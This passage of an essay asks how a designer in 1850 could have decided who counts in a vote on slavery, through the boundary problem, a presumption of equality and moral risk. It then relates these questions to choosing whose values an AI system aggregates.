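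A designer in 1850 could have defended impartial choice, although Harsanyi and Rawls did not write their versions until the twentieth century. The philosopher Adam Smith had argued in 1759 that people should judge their own conduct as a fair and well-informed spectator would. The designer could have combined this with the golden rule and asked which laws such a spectator would choose for someone who might turn out to be anyone. Both ideas were in print, but no one in 1850 seems to have turned them into a procedure.

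### Does equal standing assume what it needs to prove?

A slaveholder could have objected that the population count was rigged. Slavery rested on the idea that enslaved people's wishes didn't limit what others could do with them, and giving each of them one vote meant rejecting that idea before anyone voted.

He could have added that no vote could settle the matter. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A group can't decide democratically who belongs to it, because someone has to belong to it before it can vote. Suppose the invented county's 100 adults split over giving everyone the vote as they did over abolition. The free men would reject the idea by 24 to 6, while the 100 adults together would support it by 52 to 48. Each electorate would approve of its own membership, so their votes don't help to choose between them.

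Equal standing is a much weaker claim than abolition, though the slaveholder was right that it denies something slavery depended on. If it included abolition, any count that gave enslaved people equal votes would have freed them, and a national count probably would not have. Someone could sincerely believe that everyone should have a vote and still have no complaint about the procedure if slavery won. Equal standing is even further from a rejection of coverture, since wives might have voted to keep much of it.

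Leaving enslaved people out isn't neutral either, because it builds slavery's premise into the rule, while giving them equal standing leaves that premise out. A designer has to do one or the other, so he needs a way to decide which side must give reasons. Taylor Mill suggested that "the presumption ought to be on the side of equality", and that anyone who forbids one person what he allows another should explain why.

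Slaveholders did have explanations, such as that enslaved people were incapable of self-government or that God had given them their station. Their own laws fit the first explanation badly. Douglass pointed out in his 1852 speech that Southern states made it a crime to teach slaves to read, which would be pointless if they couldn't learn. Virginia also punished slaves for dozens of crimes, and it makes no sense to punish someone for breaking a law he can't understand. So a designer could have used evidence from the slave states to reject the claim of incapacity. The claim that God had assigned their station would have been harder to refute, since no law or census could test it.

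### Would it have been principle or hindsight?

Equal standing had public defenders in 1850, but so did many other ideas. Picking it out of that year's pamphlets because modern people agree with it would rely on hindsight. A designer at the time would have had access to the arguments of Calhoun, James Mill and the Worcester convention without knowing which of them later generations would admire.

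James Mill and Calhoun both argued that people with unchecked power abuse it, but both made a convenient exception for the power that men like them held over others. The Worcester resolution applied its principle to everyone it described. A designer in 1850 could still have noticed this difference without knowing the future, since Thompson and Wheeler had spotted James Mill's exception by 1825.

Consistency isn't enough, because a person can also become consistent by giving up the general principle. Calhoun did this when he denied that people were born equal. A designer who agreed with him would have had no inconsistency to fix.

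A designer's response to an unwelcome result would also help show whether they had chosen the rule on principle. An abolitionist who chose a population count only to end slavery would have dropped it on learning that it would probably leave 3.2 million people enslaved. One who chose it on principle would have kept it, or changed it only for a reason that also applied to other questions. By that standard, raising the weight of Black votes until abolition passes looks like hindsight, but giving each adult one vote doesn't, partly because that rule so often fails to produce what its supporters wanted.

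A designer who couldn't make up his mind could have thought about the costs of being wrong. Robinson argues that the choice between moral, compromise and epistemic solutions should turn on moral risk. She sets aside the question of who counts, but the same approach works there. Harsanyi's observer, on generous assumptions about cheap cotton, rejected slavery once each enslaved person lost more than $31 a year. Now suppose the designer thinks there is only a probability *c* that enslaved people's interests count as much as his own, and otherwise they count for nothing. Slavery then fails if the loss is greater than

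$31 / *c*

If the loss was only $100 a year, about the price of hiring one man, slavery fails whenever *c* is above 31 percent. A man who thought there was a two-thirds chance that enslaved people didn't count at all should still have rejected it.

Many white Americans had doubts at least that large. Thomas Jefferson, who enslaved hundreds of people, had called his own view that Black people were inferior "a suspicion only". A designer in 1850 could have reasoned this way without knowing later history. The drawback is that a designer who took every such doubt seriously would also have to give weight to many others whose standing is uncertain. Baum lists animals, ecosystems, future generations and AI systems among the candidates today.

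### Fixing standing before the count

Recent writers on AI alignment mostly agree that a designer can't leave the choice of standing to the system. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum (2024) repeats his earlier argument for this and cites another researcher's term, the "democratic imposition problem", for the difficulty that someone has to impose some values to set up a fair process at all.

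Baum and Slavkovik (2025; Kevin Baum, not Seth) reach a similar conclusion in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They think designers are drawn to combining people's views because it seems to let them avoid moral philosophy, but that it only moves the moral decisions into choices about whose views count (standing), how to measure them and how to aggregate them, where outsiders may not notice. They consider aggregation the most important of these choices. That was true of abolition nationally in 1850, when a vote with equal weights would probably have kept slavery and one that gave some people's votes more weight could have ended it. In South Carolina, giving everyone an ordinary vote would have been enough to end it.

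In the draft paper *Justice After Identity*, W. Russell Neuman (2026) makes the same complaint about how companies train language models. People's ratings of a model's answers shape its behavior, so choosing the raters is a political decision, though engineers tend to treat it as a technical one. He regards human preferences as evidence about what a system should do but not as the final standard, because a discriminatory policy can be popular.

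Neuman also proposes a demanding test of whether a system's principles remain defensible when the identities, interests and relative numbers of the groups change. A population count by states has trouble passing, since it would have freed an enslaved woman in South Carolina but not one in Delaware. Rawls's equal liberties pass the test. A designer who accepts it will probably want some protections that no count can override, as Kentucky adopted to protect slavery.

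Even a designer who makes the right choice has to stop people from changing who is there to be counted. Baum gives the extreme example of someone who kills everyone with different values. An AI that follows the values of the living would then agree with the killer. Americans in 1850 had less extreme methods. Enslaved Mississippians outnumbered free residents by only about 13,000, so in a state vote, owners could have ended that majority by selling about one in 23 enslaved residents out of state. Colonization and laws that kept free Black people out of a state would have had similar effects. The Worcester resolution partly guards against this because it counts how long someone has lived in the nation, not in one state.

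People can also manipulate a count by adding voters. In March 1855, Kansas Territory had about 2,900 eligible voters but recorded more than 6,000 votes in the election for its first legislature, because thousands of proslavery Missourians had crossed the border to vote. A residence requirement would have excluded them if anyone had enforced it.

Deciding in advance who has standing could also make a mistake permanent. If a designer in 1850 had permanently limited standing to existing voters, nobody else could ever have gained it. One remedy is to make it easier to add a group that must obey the rules than to remove one that already has a say. That follows from Taylor Mill's presumption of equality, and the residence requirement would still keep out the Missourians. Baum's point applies to this remedy too, because somebody has to adopt it before the first count, and in 1850 that would almost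 certainly have been a group of white men.
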